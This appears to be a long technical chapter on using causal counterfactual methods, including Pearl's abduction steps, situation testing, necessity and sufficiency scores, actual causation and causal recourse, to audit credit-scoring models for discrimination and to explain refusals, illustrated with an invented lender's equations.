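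Disparate treatment can also operate through a mediator. A lender that chooses postcode as a stand-in for race discriminates intentionally, but the effect passes through the postcode. A loan officer who gives Black applicants less help documenting their income raises their recorded debt-to-income ratios. Bhutta and colleagues acknowledge that holding this ratio fixed could hide such discrimination, though in survey data they found no sign that lenders understated minority borrowers' incomes more often than white borrowers'.

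| What the lender does | Effect in which it appears | Legal doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts points for membership of a group | Direct | Disparate treatment |
| Scores postcode in order to penalise a group | Indirect if the data include postcode, otherwise direct | Disparate treatment |
| Gives one group less help in documenting income | Indirect, through recorded income and debts | Disparate treatment |
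| Requires the same cash reserves of everyone | Indirect if the data include reserves, otherwise direct | Disparate impact, if the lender can't justify the rule |

The indirect effect is an even poorer measure of unlawful disparate impact, because it combines the effects of every criterion that depends on the mediators, including those the lender needs. A lender that refuses people who can't afford the repayments may produce a large indirect effect and still have a complete defence. A plaintiff has to challenge a particular practice, such as a limit on the debt-to-income ratio. The New York study's estimate of 2.4 points through that ratio doesn't test such a limit, because it describes the effect of changing applicants' debts rather than the lenders' limit.

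## Asking what would have happened to one applicant

Estimates from loan data are averages over thousands of people, but a refused applicant may ask whether this lender would have approved this application if the applicant had belonged to the other group. An analyst who knows the equations behind the applicant's file can work out the answer exactly. Most analysts don't know them, so they look for a similar person in the other group or calculate a probability for people like the applicant.

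### Pearl's three steps

Pearl's procedure for a question about one person has three steps: abduction, action and prediction. Abduction means working backwards from the file to the unobserved terms. The invented applicant belongs to group 1 and earns 45, so

45 = 60 − 10 + u1, which gives u1 = −5

40 = 50 − 0.2 × 45 + u2, which gives u2 = −1

Whatever u1 stands for, it leaves this applicant earning 5 thousand less than the average member of group 1. Action is the intervention do(A=0). Prediction means recalculating everything downstream with the same u1 and u2:

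I = 60 − 0 − 5 = 55

D = 50 − 0.2 × 55 − 1 = 38

S = 500 + 110 − 76 − 0 = 534

The lender would have approved the application. Abduction makes this an answer about the applicant rather than about group 0 in general. The average member of group 0 earns 60, has a debt ratio of 38 and scores 544, but the applicant would still have had the same 5-thousand shortfall in group 0.

Sometimes the file doesn't determine the unobserved terms. If the lender recorded income only as "40 to 50", u1 could be anything from −10 to 0. The score in group 0 would then lie between 524 and 544, so the answer would still be yes. With a cutoff of 530, the answer would be a probability that depends on how common each value of u1 is.

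### Why the graph is not enough

Galhotra and colleagues say that requiring the full set of equations is impractical, but the graph alone can't replace them. For example, if u1 takes the values −15, −5, 5 and 15 equally often, an alternative equation could swap two people's incomes in group 0.

| u1 | Income in group 1 | Income in group 0, original equation | Income in group 0, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
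| −15 | 35 | 45 | 55 |
| −5 | 45 | 55 | 45 |
| 5 | 55 | 65 | 65 |
| 15 | 65 | 75 | 75 |

The two versions have the same graph and produce the same distribution of incomes in each group, with membership of group 1 lowering income by 10 thousand on average. Even an experiment that assigned people to groups at random could not distinguish them. But they give opposite answers for the applicant, whose u1 is −5. Under the alternative, the applicant would still have earned 45 thousand in group 0 and had a debt ratio of 40, for a score of 510, and the lender would still have refused.

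This problem can arise even without several income levels. *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) shows that observations and experiments together can leave counterfactuals undetermined with just two yes-or-no variables. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) has an example in which two models fit the data equally well, but one predicts that a person's outcome would have stayed at y and the other predicts that it would have been −y. In general, according to *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025), a graph limits the possible counterfactuals, but an analyst has to restrict the form of the equations to get a single answer.

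The usual restriction is that each unobserved term is added to the rest of its equation, as in the invented lender's equations. *CAFE* (2026) proves that if the graph is known and every unobserved term is additive, all models that fit the same data give the same answer for each individual. The models can differ only by constants, which cancel. For example, an analyst might write the income equation as I = 63 − 10A + v, where v averages −3. The applicant's v is then −8, and their income in group 0 would be 63 − 8 = 55, as before.

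Additivity is a strong assumption, because it means that membership of group 1 lowers everyone's income by the same 10 thousand, whether they are cashiers or surgeons. If membership instead cut everyone's income by a sixth, the applicant would have earned 54 thousand in group 0 and scored 531.6. Data can help to choose between these two assumptions, because a proportional cut would make incomes spread 20% more widely in group 0 than in group 1, but data can't rule out the swap in the table. A similar pattern could easily arise if only some employers discriminated, since membership would then cost some people a lot of income and others none.

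Robertson and colleagues tried to avoid specifying a causal model. They trained their program, FairPFN, on about 1.5 million invented causal models. For each model, they generated data that included the protected attribute's influence, along with the outcomes that would have occurred without it. Given a new dataset, the program predicts outcomes with that influence removed, and the user only has to identify the protected attribute's column. The analyst doesn't have to commit to a single causal graph that may be wrong, but when several causal explanations fit the data equally well, the result depends on how often each kind appeared among the invented models.

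### Matching the applicant to someone in the other group

An analyst without equations can use a real person in place of the counterfactual one. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, match each applicant with someone from the other group who had the same recorded outcome, such as having repaid, choosing the person with the most similar finances. They then check whether the same inputs account for both people's scores. They explicitly do not claim that their matches are valid causal counterfactuals.

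To compare two people's scores, they measure how far each input moves each score from the score of a baseline file, using the same baseline for both people. Separate baselines can create a difference by themselves. If one person earns $60,000 in a group that averages $50,000, and the match earns $62,000 in a group that averages $55,000, income seems to contribute 10 units for the first and 7 for the second, even if the model gives income the same weight for both. With a shared baseline of $50,000, the contributions are 10 and 12, which reflects the real difference in income.

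Their measure of inconsistency runs from 0 to 1. On the German loan data, an ordinary neural network averaged 0.56, and one trained to be consistent averaged 0.21. They classed 68% of applicants under the ordinary network as having the same decision as their match but a different explanation. Under three established methods for equalising outcomes between groups, the share was about 90%. On American mortgage data from 2024, inconsistency fell to 0.26, from between 0.36 and 0.40.

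Two matched applicants can receive the same decision with different explanations even when there is no hidden bias, although Popoola and Sheppard regard this pattern as a sign of it. The blind version of the invented lender scores everyone as 500 + 2I − 2D. It gives 522 both to a member of group 1 with an income of 49 and a debt ratio of 38 and to a member of group 0 with an income of 51 and a debt ratio of 40. Compared with a baseline of 50 and 40, the first person loses 2 points for income and gains 4 for debt, while the second gains 2 for income and nothing for debt. The inconsistency between them is 0.85, although the program treats both groups identically. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that differences between matched people can produce some inconsistency, but they expect it to be small when the matches are close. It is large here because both people are close to the baseline and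 the measure compares only the proportions of the contributions, not their size.

Matching on income is the main difficulty in asking what would have happened to the applicant. The invented applicant's closest match in group 0 also has an income of 45 and a debt ratio of 40, and scores 510, so matching recovers the input-only effect of 5 points. This is the right comparison for an analyst who wants to know how the lender treats two people with the same finances. But using it to infer what would have happened to the applicant assumes that group membership had no effect on income. In the invented example, a member of group 0 who earns 45 has a u1 of −15, compared with the applicant's −5. The match therefore had considerably worse schooling, health or luck than the applicant, and reached the same income only because group 0 earns more.

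Matching on repayment is also difficult because refused applicants have no repayment record. Public mortgage data don't record repayment for anyone, so the outcome in those data is presumably the lender's decision, which the auditor may suspect of bias.

*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) combines matching with Pearl's three steps. Situation testing detects discrimination by comparing a complainant with two sets of similar people, one from the complainant's own group and one from the other group. In Alvarez and Ruggieri's version, the first set still resembles the complainant, but the second resembles the complainant's calculated counterfactual. In their example, a bank turns down a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. According to their equations, she would have had a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852 if she were a man. They therefore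 compare women whose salaries and balances are close to hers with men whose salaries and balances are close to those higher figures.

They then subtract the refusal rate near the counterfactual, p_t, from the rate near the complainant, p_c. With k people in each set, the lower limit of a 95% confidence interval is

p_c − p_t − 1.645 × √{[p_c(1 − p_c) + p_t(1 − p_t)] / k}

Suppose the invented lender refused 12 of the 15 members of group 1 closest to the applicant, and 3 of the 15 members of group 0 closest to an income of 55 and a debt ratio of 38. The difference in refusal rates is 0.60 and its lower limit is 0.36, which is evidence of discrimination by their definition. Ordinary situation testing would use members of group 0 with incomes near 45. If the lender refused 11 of those 15, the difference would be 0.07 and its lower limit −0.19, so there would be no such evidence.

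In their experiments, the new version found more cases than ordinary situation testing, including some where the model was counterfactually fair. That can happen near a cutoff, where the complainant and the counterfactual get the same decision but the applicants similar to each of them don't. They also examined claims involving two attributes, such as sex and race. As they describe it, EU law recognises discrimination against someone both as a woman and as a non-white person, but not discrimination that affects only non-white women. They found that testing the two attributes separately missed cases of the second kind.

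The comparison group is useful for judging human decisions, which vary from one file to the next. It matters less for a fixed program, because the auditor can submit the counterfactual file and read the score. The confidence interval covers only the variation among neighbours, not the uncertainty in the equations. Alvarez and Ruggieri treat the equations as a view agreed among experts and interested parties, because nobody can know the true ones. If the swapped equation in the table were correct, the comparison group would have incomes near 45 and the applicant would no longer have a case.

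Any lender that relies on income will tend to fail this test when the groups' incomes differ enough. Alvarez and Ruggieri therefore treat failing the test as evidence only of potential discrimination, which the lender could still justify in court.

### Necessity and sufficiency scores

Galhotra and colleagues ask for less than a verdict on each person. They define two probabilities for an attribute with a better value x and a worse value x′:

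necessity = P(refused if the attribute were x′ | it is x, approved)

sufficiency = P(approved if the attribute were x | it is x′, refused)

Necessity is the chance that an applicant who got the loan would have been refused with the worse value of the attribute. Sufficiency is the chance that an applicant who was refused would have got the loan with the better value. An analyst can calculate both scores for all applicants or only for those who share certain characteristics. Changing the attribute also changes whatever it affects, so the scores include indirect influence. If both scores are zero for a protected attribute, the model is counterfactually fair.

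Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants with a clean payment history and 50% of those with a poor one. To get from these rates to the scores, an analyst can make two assumptions. One is that there is no confounding, so that the people with clean histories would have had a 50% approval rate if their histories had been poor. The other is monotonicity, which here means that a clean history never costs anybody a loan. Then

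necessity = (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.375

sufficiency = (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6

Sorting 100 applicants by how the lender would respond to each history shows where these numbers come from, and what happens without monotonicity.

| The lender would approve the applicant | With monotonicity | Opposite extreme |
|---|---|---|
| With either history | 50 | 30 |
| Only with a clean history | 30 | 50 |
| Only with a poor history | 0 | 20 |
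| With neither | 20 | 0 |

Both columns give approval rates of 80% with a clean history and 50% with a poor one. Of every 100 applicants, then, 80 would get a loan with a clean history and 50 would be refused with a poor one. With monotonicity, 30 people are in both groups, so necessity is 30/80, or 0.375, and sufficiency is 30/50, or 0.6. Without monotonicity, as many as 50 people could be in both, so necessity could be anywhere from 0.375 to 0.625 and sufficiency anywhere from 0.6 to 1. Monotonicity would fail if a poor history helped some applicants, which might happen if the lender had a special product for people rebuilding their credit.

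Confounding changes the numbers too. If people with clean histories also earn more, some of them would have been good candidates even with a poor history. Galhotra and colleagues therefore compare them with poor-history applicants who have similar incomes. If the approval rate for this comparison group is 60% instead of 50%, necessity falls to (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.25. This adjustment works only for common causes that the lender recorded, and hidden ones would widen the ranges further.

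The scores describe a group of people rather than any one person in it. With a fixed program, a necessity of 0.375 means that 30 of the 80 approved applicants would have been rejected without a clean history and the other 50 would still have been approved, not that each applicant's approval depended 37.5% on it. We can't tell from the approval rates which applicants were the 30. For the invented applicant, whose equations are known, the sufficiency of belonging to group 0 is 1.

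### The German credit experiments

Galhotra and colleagues built these scores into a system called LEWIS and tried it on the German data. They used the causal graph from Chiappa and Gillam's study and a random forest classifier. Current account status and credit history had sufficiency scores close to 1, while every attribute had a low necessity score. The researchers say the necessity scores are low because approved applicants usually have several things in their favour, so making one of them worse seldom reverses the decision.

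The formulas can be read more simply as describing approval rates. Sufficiency is close to 1 whenever nearly everyone with the best value of an attribute is approved, and necessity is low whenever many people with the worst value are also approved. We can interpret these scores causally only if the graph is right and monotonicity holds.

The scores also differed between groups of applicants. Raising the account balance from below zero to above 200 Deutschmarks was more likely to reverse a refusal for older applicants than for younger ones, which the researchers attribute to older people's longer record of good credit. The system also reports probabilities for individual applicants. For example, it reported that one refused applicant would have had a 28% chance of approval if the loan had been for furniture, and that one approved applicant would have had a 53% chance of refusal with a worse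 credit history. The same scores can be used to search for changes that would lead to approval, known as recourse.

Later work uses these probabilities to evaluate other methods. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) applied four rule-based methods to the German data and found necessity scores of 0.72 to 0.82 and sufficiency scores of 0.51 to 0.62. These scores are not directly comparable with those for single attributes.

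Nobody knows the true counterfactuals for real applicants, so Galhotra and colleagues checked their method on 10,000 simulated ones, for whom they could follow Pearl's three steps. The estimated scores were close to the true ones. The Shapley values for age and sex, however, were near zero, because in the simulation these attributes affected the output only through account status and savings. The researchers count this against Shapley values, but it is a fault only if the question is about more than how the program itself uses age and sex.

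They also tested what happens when monotonicity fails. They measured the violation as the share of approved people with the worse value who would have been refused with the better one. In their simulation, the estimates stayed within 5% of the truth as long as this share was below 0.25, but this isn't a general rule. In the payment-history example, a violation of 0.25 means that 12.5 of every 100 applicants would get a loan only with a poor history. For the approval rates to stay at 80% and 50%, another 42.5 would have to get one only with a clean history. The true necessity would be 0.53 and the true sufficiency 0.85, while the formulas would still give 0.375 and 0.6.

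### A bank that checks only men's credit

The simple counterfactual test can give a strange answer even when the equations are fully known. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, describe the Old Boys' Club Bank, which checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else without a check. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is turned down. Most people would say the bank refused her because she is a woman, since it never looked at her credit.

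The usual test of whether something caused an outcome is whether the outcome would have been different without it. If Alice had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and refused her because it was bad. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have refused her because she is a woman. By this test, neither her gender nor her credit was a cause. Changing both would get her the loan, but this treats the two alike.

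The problem could arise in court. If the bank had skipped the credit check for Black applicants instead of for women, a Black applicant with bad credit might fail the but-for test that *Comcast* set for section 1981 claims. ECOA would be a better basis for a claim because it also covers the bank's refusal to check the applicant's credit.

An earlier method for loan classifiers doesn't separate Alice's gender from her credit either. Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes*, first look for a single input whose change would reverse the refusal. If there is none, they try again after changing other inputs in ways that leave the refusal in place. An input that reverses the refusal only after n other changes has a responsibility of 1/(1 + n). In the invented lender's program, changing only the applicant's group gives a score of 510, which is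 still a refusal. Raising income to 50 first gives 515, also a refusal, and then changing the group gives 520, an approval. Group membership therefore has a responsibility of one half, while income has a responsibility of 1 because a large enough rise reverses the refusal by itself. For Alice, changing gender reverses the refusal only after credit changes, and vice versa, so each has a responsibility of one half.

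Bertossi and colleagues refine this by averaging over the values that an input usually takes. To show why, they describe a customer whom a bank rejected but would have approved had she been born in Luxembourg. Her birthplace is a poor explanation for the rejection if the bank also turned down almost everyone like her who was born outside Luxembourg.

Urbaniak and colleagues use a definition of actual causation by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, which does distinguish the two. Actual causation concerns what brought about one particular event, as opposed to what tends to bring about events of that kind. In Halpern's definition, an attribute's value caused an outcome if three conditions hold:

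1. The attribute really had that value, and the outcome really happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that holding them at their actual values and changing the attribute would have changed the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the proposed cause would do.

In the bank's rules, one variable records whether the applicant failed a credit check. The bank never checked Alice's credit, so she didn't fail. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and changes her gender, the bank sees a man who has not failed a check and grants the loan, so gender was a cause. Her credit was not a cause, because the bank refuses all women, and changing her credit would make no difference whatever else the analyst held fixed. For Bob, a man with bad credit, the cause was his credit, not his gender. The bank did check his credit and would have granted the loan if it had been good.

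The natural direct effect is defined by the same operation, holding the failed-check variable at the value it has for Alice as a woman. Her gender has a direct effect on the decision but no total effect, because a failed check would have cancelled the direct advantage of being a man. For the invented applicant, no variable needs to be held fixed. Changing the applicant's group and letting income change with it turns the refusal into an approval, so under Halpern's definition group membership was an actual cause of the refusal, even in the blind version of the program.

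The definition's answer depends on how the analyst writes the model. Suppose the analyst records the credit check as "not performed", "passed" or "failed", and writes that the bank lends only to people who passed. This version makes the same decision as the original on every possible file. But if the analyst holds "not performed" fixed and makes Alice a man, the bank still refuses the loan. Her two attributes are then a cause only as a pair. The original version gives the intuitive answer because it treats someone the bank never checked like someone who passed. An auditor who has the program can avoid this dispute by logging which steps it ran for Alice and confirming that it never used her credit.

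### Degrees of responsibility

Halpern's definition gives a yes-or-no answer, and to apply it an analyst may have to search every combination of variables to hold fixed. Urbaniak and colleagues replace the search with an average. Their score, called probabilistic causal impact, can also be used when a bank acts partly at random.

They illustrate it with a less rigid version of the bank, which checks 20% of women and 90% of men and refuses everyone else. It accepts 5% of the men who fail the check and refuses 10% of the women who pass. Changing only Alice's gender would give her a 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% chance of getting the loan, and changing only her credit would give her a 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% chance. A score based on these figures would assign more of the blame to her credit than to her gender.

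The new score comes from repeated simulation. In each run the computer draws the bank's random choices, picks one or both of the attributes to change, and decides at random whether to hold the failed-check variable at its original value. It then runs the model once with Alice's real attributes and once with the changed ones, using the same random choices, and counts how often a refusal becomes an approval. The published figures imply these probabilities:

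| Attribute changed | Check result free to change | Check result held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 4.5% | 71% |
| Credit | 18% | 0% |
| Both | 90% | 71% |

Gender's score averages the four cells in which gender changes, and credit's score the four in which credit changes. Each average is then multiplied by two thirds, the share of runs that include a given attribute. Urbaniak and colleagues report 0.263 for gender and 0.199 for credit. If the check result is never held fixed, the scores are 0.210 and 0.240, and credit wrongly comes first. The printed calculation applies the factor of two thirds twice, although the paper's definition includes it only once. Applying it once gives 0.394 and 0.298 for the version with the check held fixed, which doesn't change the ranking.

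The size of the scores depends heavily on the analyst's choices. About 90% of credit's score comes from runs that also change gender, so we can learn little from it about what better credit would have done for Alice. Changing only one attribute per run would give averages of 38% for gender and 9% for credit. The ranking also depends on how often the simulation holds the check fixed. The paper holds it fixed in half the runs, and gender ranks first only if it is fixed in more than about 16% of them.

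The simulation also includes the 20% of cases in which the bank would have checked Alice, although in her story it didn't. If the bank's records show that it never checked her, Pearl's abduction step excludes those cases. Changing only her credit would then get her the loan with probability 0, and changing only her gender would get it with probability 4.4%. The simple counterfactual then ranks gender above credit without holding anything fixed, although 4.4% still understates how much her gender mattered. So part of the original problem came from not using the information in the bank's records about her application.

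Averaging makes larger problems manageable. On a family of test problems, the exhaustive search ran out of time at about 17 variables, while the simulation could handle at least 73 within an hour. With up to about 60 variables, the simulation identified the right causes more than 85% of the time. It can still miss a cause that shows up only when the computer holds a rare combination of variables fixed.

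Every run requires a complete causal model, with equations and a distribution for the random terms, because the computer has to simulate the same applicant twice. If several models fit the data, Urbaniak and colleagues average over them according to how plausible each is, so the result depends on the analyst's initial assumptions. Alice's model is easy to provide because neither her gender nor her credit affects the other, and everything else in it is the bank's own procedure, which the bank can look up. For an applicant whose group membership affected their income, the analyst would also need the equation for income, and couldn't tell from the loan data whether that equation should give the applicant 55 or 45.

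## Giving applicants reasons and advice

A lender has to write to a refused applicant even if no one can work out what that person would have earned in another group. The letter usually gives a few reasons for the refusal and sometimes advice on what to change. The lender can produce both by running its model on other files, but the results depend heavily on which files it chooses.

### From a score to a few reasons

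To find reasons to give an applicant, a lender picks another file to compare with the applicant's, divides the gap between the two scores among the inputs, counting closely related inputs as one, and reports the inputs with the largest shares. Nair, Feng and colleagues set out this method in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) while working on model risk at the American bank Wells Fargo. In a model that only adds up points, an input's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between its values in the two files.

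The invented applicant belongs to group 1, earns 45 and has a debt ratio of 40. Three comparisons put the reasons for the score of 505 in three different orders:

| Input | Average applicant (income 55, debt ratio 39, half in group 1) | Very strong file (100, 10, group 0) | Similar file that passed (46, 33, group 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −20 | −110 | −2 |
| Debt ratio | −2 | −60 | −14 |
| Group | −2.5 | −5 | 0 |
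| Whole gap | −24.5 | −175 | −16 |

Income ranks first in two of the comparisons, but the debt ratio ranks first when the applicant is compared with a similar person who got the loan. Group membership is not on that list because both people belong to group 1, although the program still deducts five points from each of them. A lender could therefore keep an unlawful deduction out of its notices by comparing applicants only with members of their own group.

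Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly compare applicants with a file whose values are near the best possible, and suggest that the median would be more reasonable. Comparison with a near-perfect file gives more weight to inputs with a wide range, such as income, because almost everyone falls far short of the top. Both of Regulation B's comparisons use averages, so a lender that uses a near-perfect file may get a different leading reason and would then find it hard to argue that its method gives "substantially similar" results.

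Dividing the gap is harder when points depend on two inputs at once. Suppose the lender also deducted 10 points from anyone with an income below 50 and a debt ratio above 35. An analyst starts from an approved file with an income of 55 and a debt ratio of 34, then changes one input at a time to the applicant's values. Whichever input changes second triggers the deduction. Nair and colleagues average over both orders, so each input gets 5 of the 10 points. With more inputs they average over every order, which gives a Shapley value based on a single comparison file. For 20 inputs this could take about a million runs of the program, but only 760 if the model combines inputs no more than two at a time.

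Some inputs have to change together. A card's utilisation is its balance divided by its limit, so changing utilisation alone would create a file that nobody could have. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, by Agus Sudjianto and Denis Burakov, therefore treats balance, limit and utilisation as one block. But the lender can't tell from the block's share whether to write "balance too high" or "limit too low" in the notice.

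### Use by the model and information about risk

Sudjianto and Burakov also measure how much an input reveals about default once the rest of the file is known. Suppose that 10% of applicants with the same missed payments, file age and other details default, but that the figure is 20% for those who also have this applicant's card balances and limits. Knowing about the cards therefore makes the odds of default 2.25 times as high (0.25 instead of about 0.11). The conditional weight of evidence is the natural logarithm of 2.25, which is 0.81. In general, for a block j,

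W_j = log odds(default | whole file) − log odds(default | file without block j)

A column's weight, which measures what it adds to the other columns, can differ sharply from the number of points the program deducts for it. If a file records the same missed payment in two columns, neither adds anything to the other, so both have a weight of zero. The program may still deduct points for each, and a refusal notice has to reflect those deductions.

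Real data don't include anyone's true risk, so Sudjianto and Burakov simulated it. They ran five simulations of 300,000 credit files each. Three hidden factors (financial stress, credit maturity and appetite for new credit) generated six blocks of inputs: revolving credit such as cards, missed payments, file age, recent credit seeking, instalment debt and public records. They used a known formula to calculate each file's probability of default, which averaged 8.7%. They then fitted a gradient-boosted model and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. In each run, they compared each of 400 refused applicants with 50 people who had narrowly passed.

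Missed payments were the leading reason for 57% of refused applicants, and revolving credit for 26%. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula changed the leading reason for about 7% of applicants, while replacing the randomly chosen comparison files with the most similar ones changed it for 32%. The choice of comparison files therefore affected the reasons far more than the model's errors did, although this model was unusually accurate.

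One applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of their credit limit. When the applicant was compared with randomly chosen people who had passed, the gap in log odds was 1.76. Missed payments contributed 1.87, which exceeds the gap because other inputs counted in the applicant's favour, and revolving credit contributed −0.07. The most similar people who had passed had all missed payments too, but used only 27% of their limits on average. When the applicant was compared with them, revolving credit contributed 1.14 and missed payments 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the contributions changed so much.

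Across the refused applicants, revolving credit contributed 0.42 to the gap on average, but its conditional weight of evidence was only 0.19. The true formula, compared with the same files, gave revolving credit a contribution of 0.40, so the difference between the two measures doesn't show that the model relied on it too much. They differ because the contribution compares applicants with people who passed, while the weight of evidence compares them with people whose files are otherwise the same. Comparing these two figures is therefore not enough to justify or criticize the weight a lender gives an input.

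A real lender would have to estimate the evidence by fitting a second model without the block. Training that model on the first model's predicted probabilities gave typical errors of 0.09 to 0.18, compared with 0.15 to 0.21 when training on actual defaults. For instalment debt, the error was about as large as the evidence itself. For refused applicants in the simulation, using data only from accepted applicants, as lenders usually must, raised the evidence from revolving credit by an average of 0.54 and the evidence from missed payments by an average of 0.74.

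### The nearest approved file

A list of reasons doesn't tell the applicant how much has to change. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes the usual method, in which an algorithm searches for the file that is most like the applicant's but gets a different decision. The lender doesn't have to reveal how its model works, and most people can understand the explanation.

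The answer depends on how the algorithm measures similarity. Suppose it uses straight-line distance and counts a thousand of income, one point of debt ratio and a change of group as equally large steps. The nearest approved file for the invented applicant is then in group 0, with an income of 47.5 and a debt ratio of 37.5. Since the applicant can't change group, the lender might forbid that step, and the nearest file would then have an income of 48.75 and a debt ratio of 36.25. If one point of debt ratio also counted as much as five thousand of income, the nearest file would have an income of 52.2 and a debt ratio of 39.7. All three files score 520.

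Even a file that changes only income and debt may not describe what would happen if the applicant acted on it. In the invented lender's equations, raising income from 45 to 48.75 lowers the debt ratio only from 40 to 39.25. To reach the file's ratio of 36.25, the applicant would also have to pay off enough debt to remove another three points. Huang and Grote credit Karimi and colleagues (2021) with the general objection that the nearest file shows what would have to be different but not how to achieve it, because the search doesn't account for how inputs affect each other.

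### Advice about actions

Karimi and colleagues proposed causal recourse, which searches for the approval-producing action that takes the least effort, rather than for the nearest file that would be approved. The calculation follows Pearl's three steps, with the applicant's action as the intervention.

The invented applicant needs 15 more points. If the debt ratio stays at 40, each extra thousand of income adds 2 points, so income must rise by

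15 / 2 = 7.5 thousand, to 52.5

If a higher income also lowers the debt ratio by 0.2 points per thousand, each thousand adds 2 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.4 points, and the necessary rise is

15 / 2.4 = 6.25 thousand, to 51.25

The debt ratio then falls to 38.75. The applicant could instead pay off debt until the ratio reached 32.5, which wouldn't affect income. The best choice depends on how hard each action is for the applicant, which the lender doesn't know.

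Ignoring the effect on debt makes the advice too demanding here, but ignoring other effects can make it too optimistic. Suppose the lender gave 3 points for each year in the current job, and the applicant could earn more only by leaving a job held for four years. Raising income by 6.25 thousand would then gain 15 points for income but lose 12 for time in the job.

Causal recourse also fails if the equations are wrong. In an earlier example, parents' wealth could lead an analyst to estimate that each thousand of income lowers the debt ratio by 0.3 points instead of 0.2. The analyst would then advise the applicant to raise their income by 5.77 thousand. An applicant who did so would score 518.8 and be refused again. Advice that holds the debt ratio fixed is safer in this case, because the advised rise is larger than the applicant needs.

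### When the model changes before the applicant returns

Following advice can take months, and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, call a method of giving advice performatively valid if everyone the old model would accept after following the advice would also be accepted by the updated model. This must hold however much of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice.

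Advice about an input that predicts repayment without causing it can become less effective as more applicants follow it. Suppose the lender gives 15 points for having a savings account because 5% of borrowers with an account default, compared with 15% of those without one. Accounts predict repayment because people with spare money tend to open them, and opening one doesn't itself make an applicant more likely to repay. The lender tells refused applicants to open an account, and many open empty ones. If they make up half the account holders in the next training data and still default at 15%, the default rate among account holders rises to 10%. This halves the gap between holders and non-holders, so the retrained model might give only 7.5 points for an account. The invented applicant would have reached 520 under the old model but scores 512.5 under the new one.

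The lender could promise to honour its earlier advice for, say, a year. That would protect the applicant, but the lender would be approving people whose risk hadn't changed. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) avoid this conflict by defining recourse more strictly. For them, good advice changes both the decision and the outcome the lender is trying to predict, so that the applicant gets the loan and repays it. To give such advice, a lender needs to know what causes default, which a scoring model doesn't show.

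### Reasons, advice and evidence of discrimination

Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contestability, which aims to overturn a past one. The two usually require different facts, because advice has to concern things applicants can change, while a discrimination complaint usually concerns things they can't, such as race or age. A refusal notice has a third purpose, which is to report what lowered the score.

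| Fact about the invented applicant | As a reason | As advice | As evidence of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income cost 20 points against the average applicant | Useful | Weak, since it sets no target | None |
| An income of 51.25 would have brought approval | Incomplete | Useful if the equations are right | None |
| The program deducts 5 points for group 1 | Required if it is a principal reason | Useless | Strong evidence of disparate treatment |
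| The applicant would have scored 534 in group 0 | Not a scored factor | Useless | Shows a total effect, which may be lawful |

A lender that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can choose a harmless one. In an example from Huang and Grote, a job applicant named Kenji would have been hired with one more year of experience, the smallest change that works. He would also have been hired if he had been white. They argue that he should be able to rely on the second fact even though the algorithm would report only the first. Changing one attribute at a time may also miss discrimination, because a program could reject an applicant after a change to white or to male alone but accept them after both changes. The number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of protected attributes.

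They propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes a similar legal right for refused borrowers and others to test altered inputs and use the results in an appeal. This right would expose the invented lender's deduction only if the applicant could see scores. Changing the group entry raises the score to 510, which is still a refusal, so an applicant who saw only decisions would see no difference.

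Showing scores makes the lender's model easier to copy. Anyone could recover the invented lender's formula from the scores of four well-chosen files, and Huang and Grote accept that lenders would have to limit how many questions applicants can ask, to protect privacy and secrecy. An auditor or regulator with access to the program doesn't face that limit, and is better placed than a single applicant to search for discrimination.

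### Whether an explanation can show that a refusal was wrong

Applicants who don't suspect discrimination may still think the lender misjudged them. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanation methods can't establish that it did. They count a refusal as mistaken if the applicant's true chance of repaying, given the facts in the file, met the lender's own standard.

In their argument about counterfactuals, an applicant is refused, an almost identical file is approved, and everyone agrees that the two should be treated alike. One of the decisions must then be wrong, but it could be the approval, so the applicant has not shown that the refusal was a mistake. Any program with a cutoff will treat some nearly identical files differently.

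They reach similar conclusions about two other methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the program's outputs around the applicant's file. If a higher income lowers the predicted chance of repayment in the linear model, when it should never do so, some of the program's predictions nearby must be inaccurate, provided the linear model fits well enough. Anchors finds a set of conditions under which the program nearly always gives the same decision. If those conditions overlap enough with ones that ought to produce the opposite decision, at least one nearby decision is wrong. Neither result shows that the applicant should have got the loan.

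Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence. One is an error in the file. If the invented applicant's debt ratio was really 32, the correct score is 521 and the lender should approve the loan. Another is relevant information that the program didn't use, such as a signed contract for a better job. The third is disagreement among equally good models. If 30 of 100 such models would approve an applicant and 70 would refuse, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about that person, because at least 30 of the models are wrong whichever decision is right.

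The last kind of evidence, disagreement between models, is weaker than they suggest. Like a counterfactual, it shows that some output is wrong, but not that this decision is. If the applicant should be refused, the 30 models that approve are the ones in error. The disagreement does show that the outcome depended partly on arbitrary choices in training, which may be a good reason for a human to review the case.

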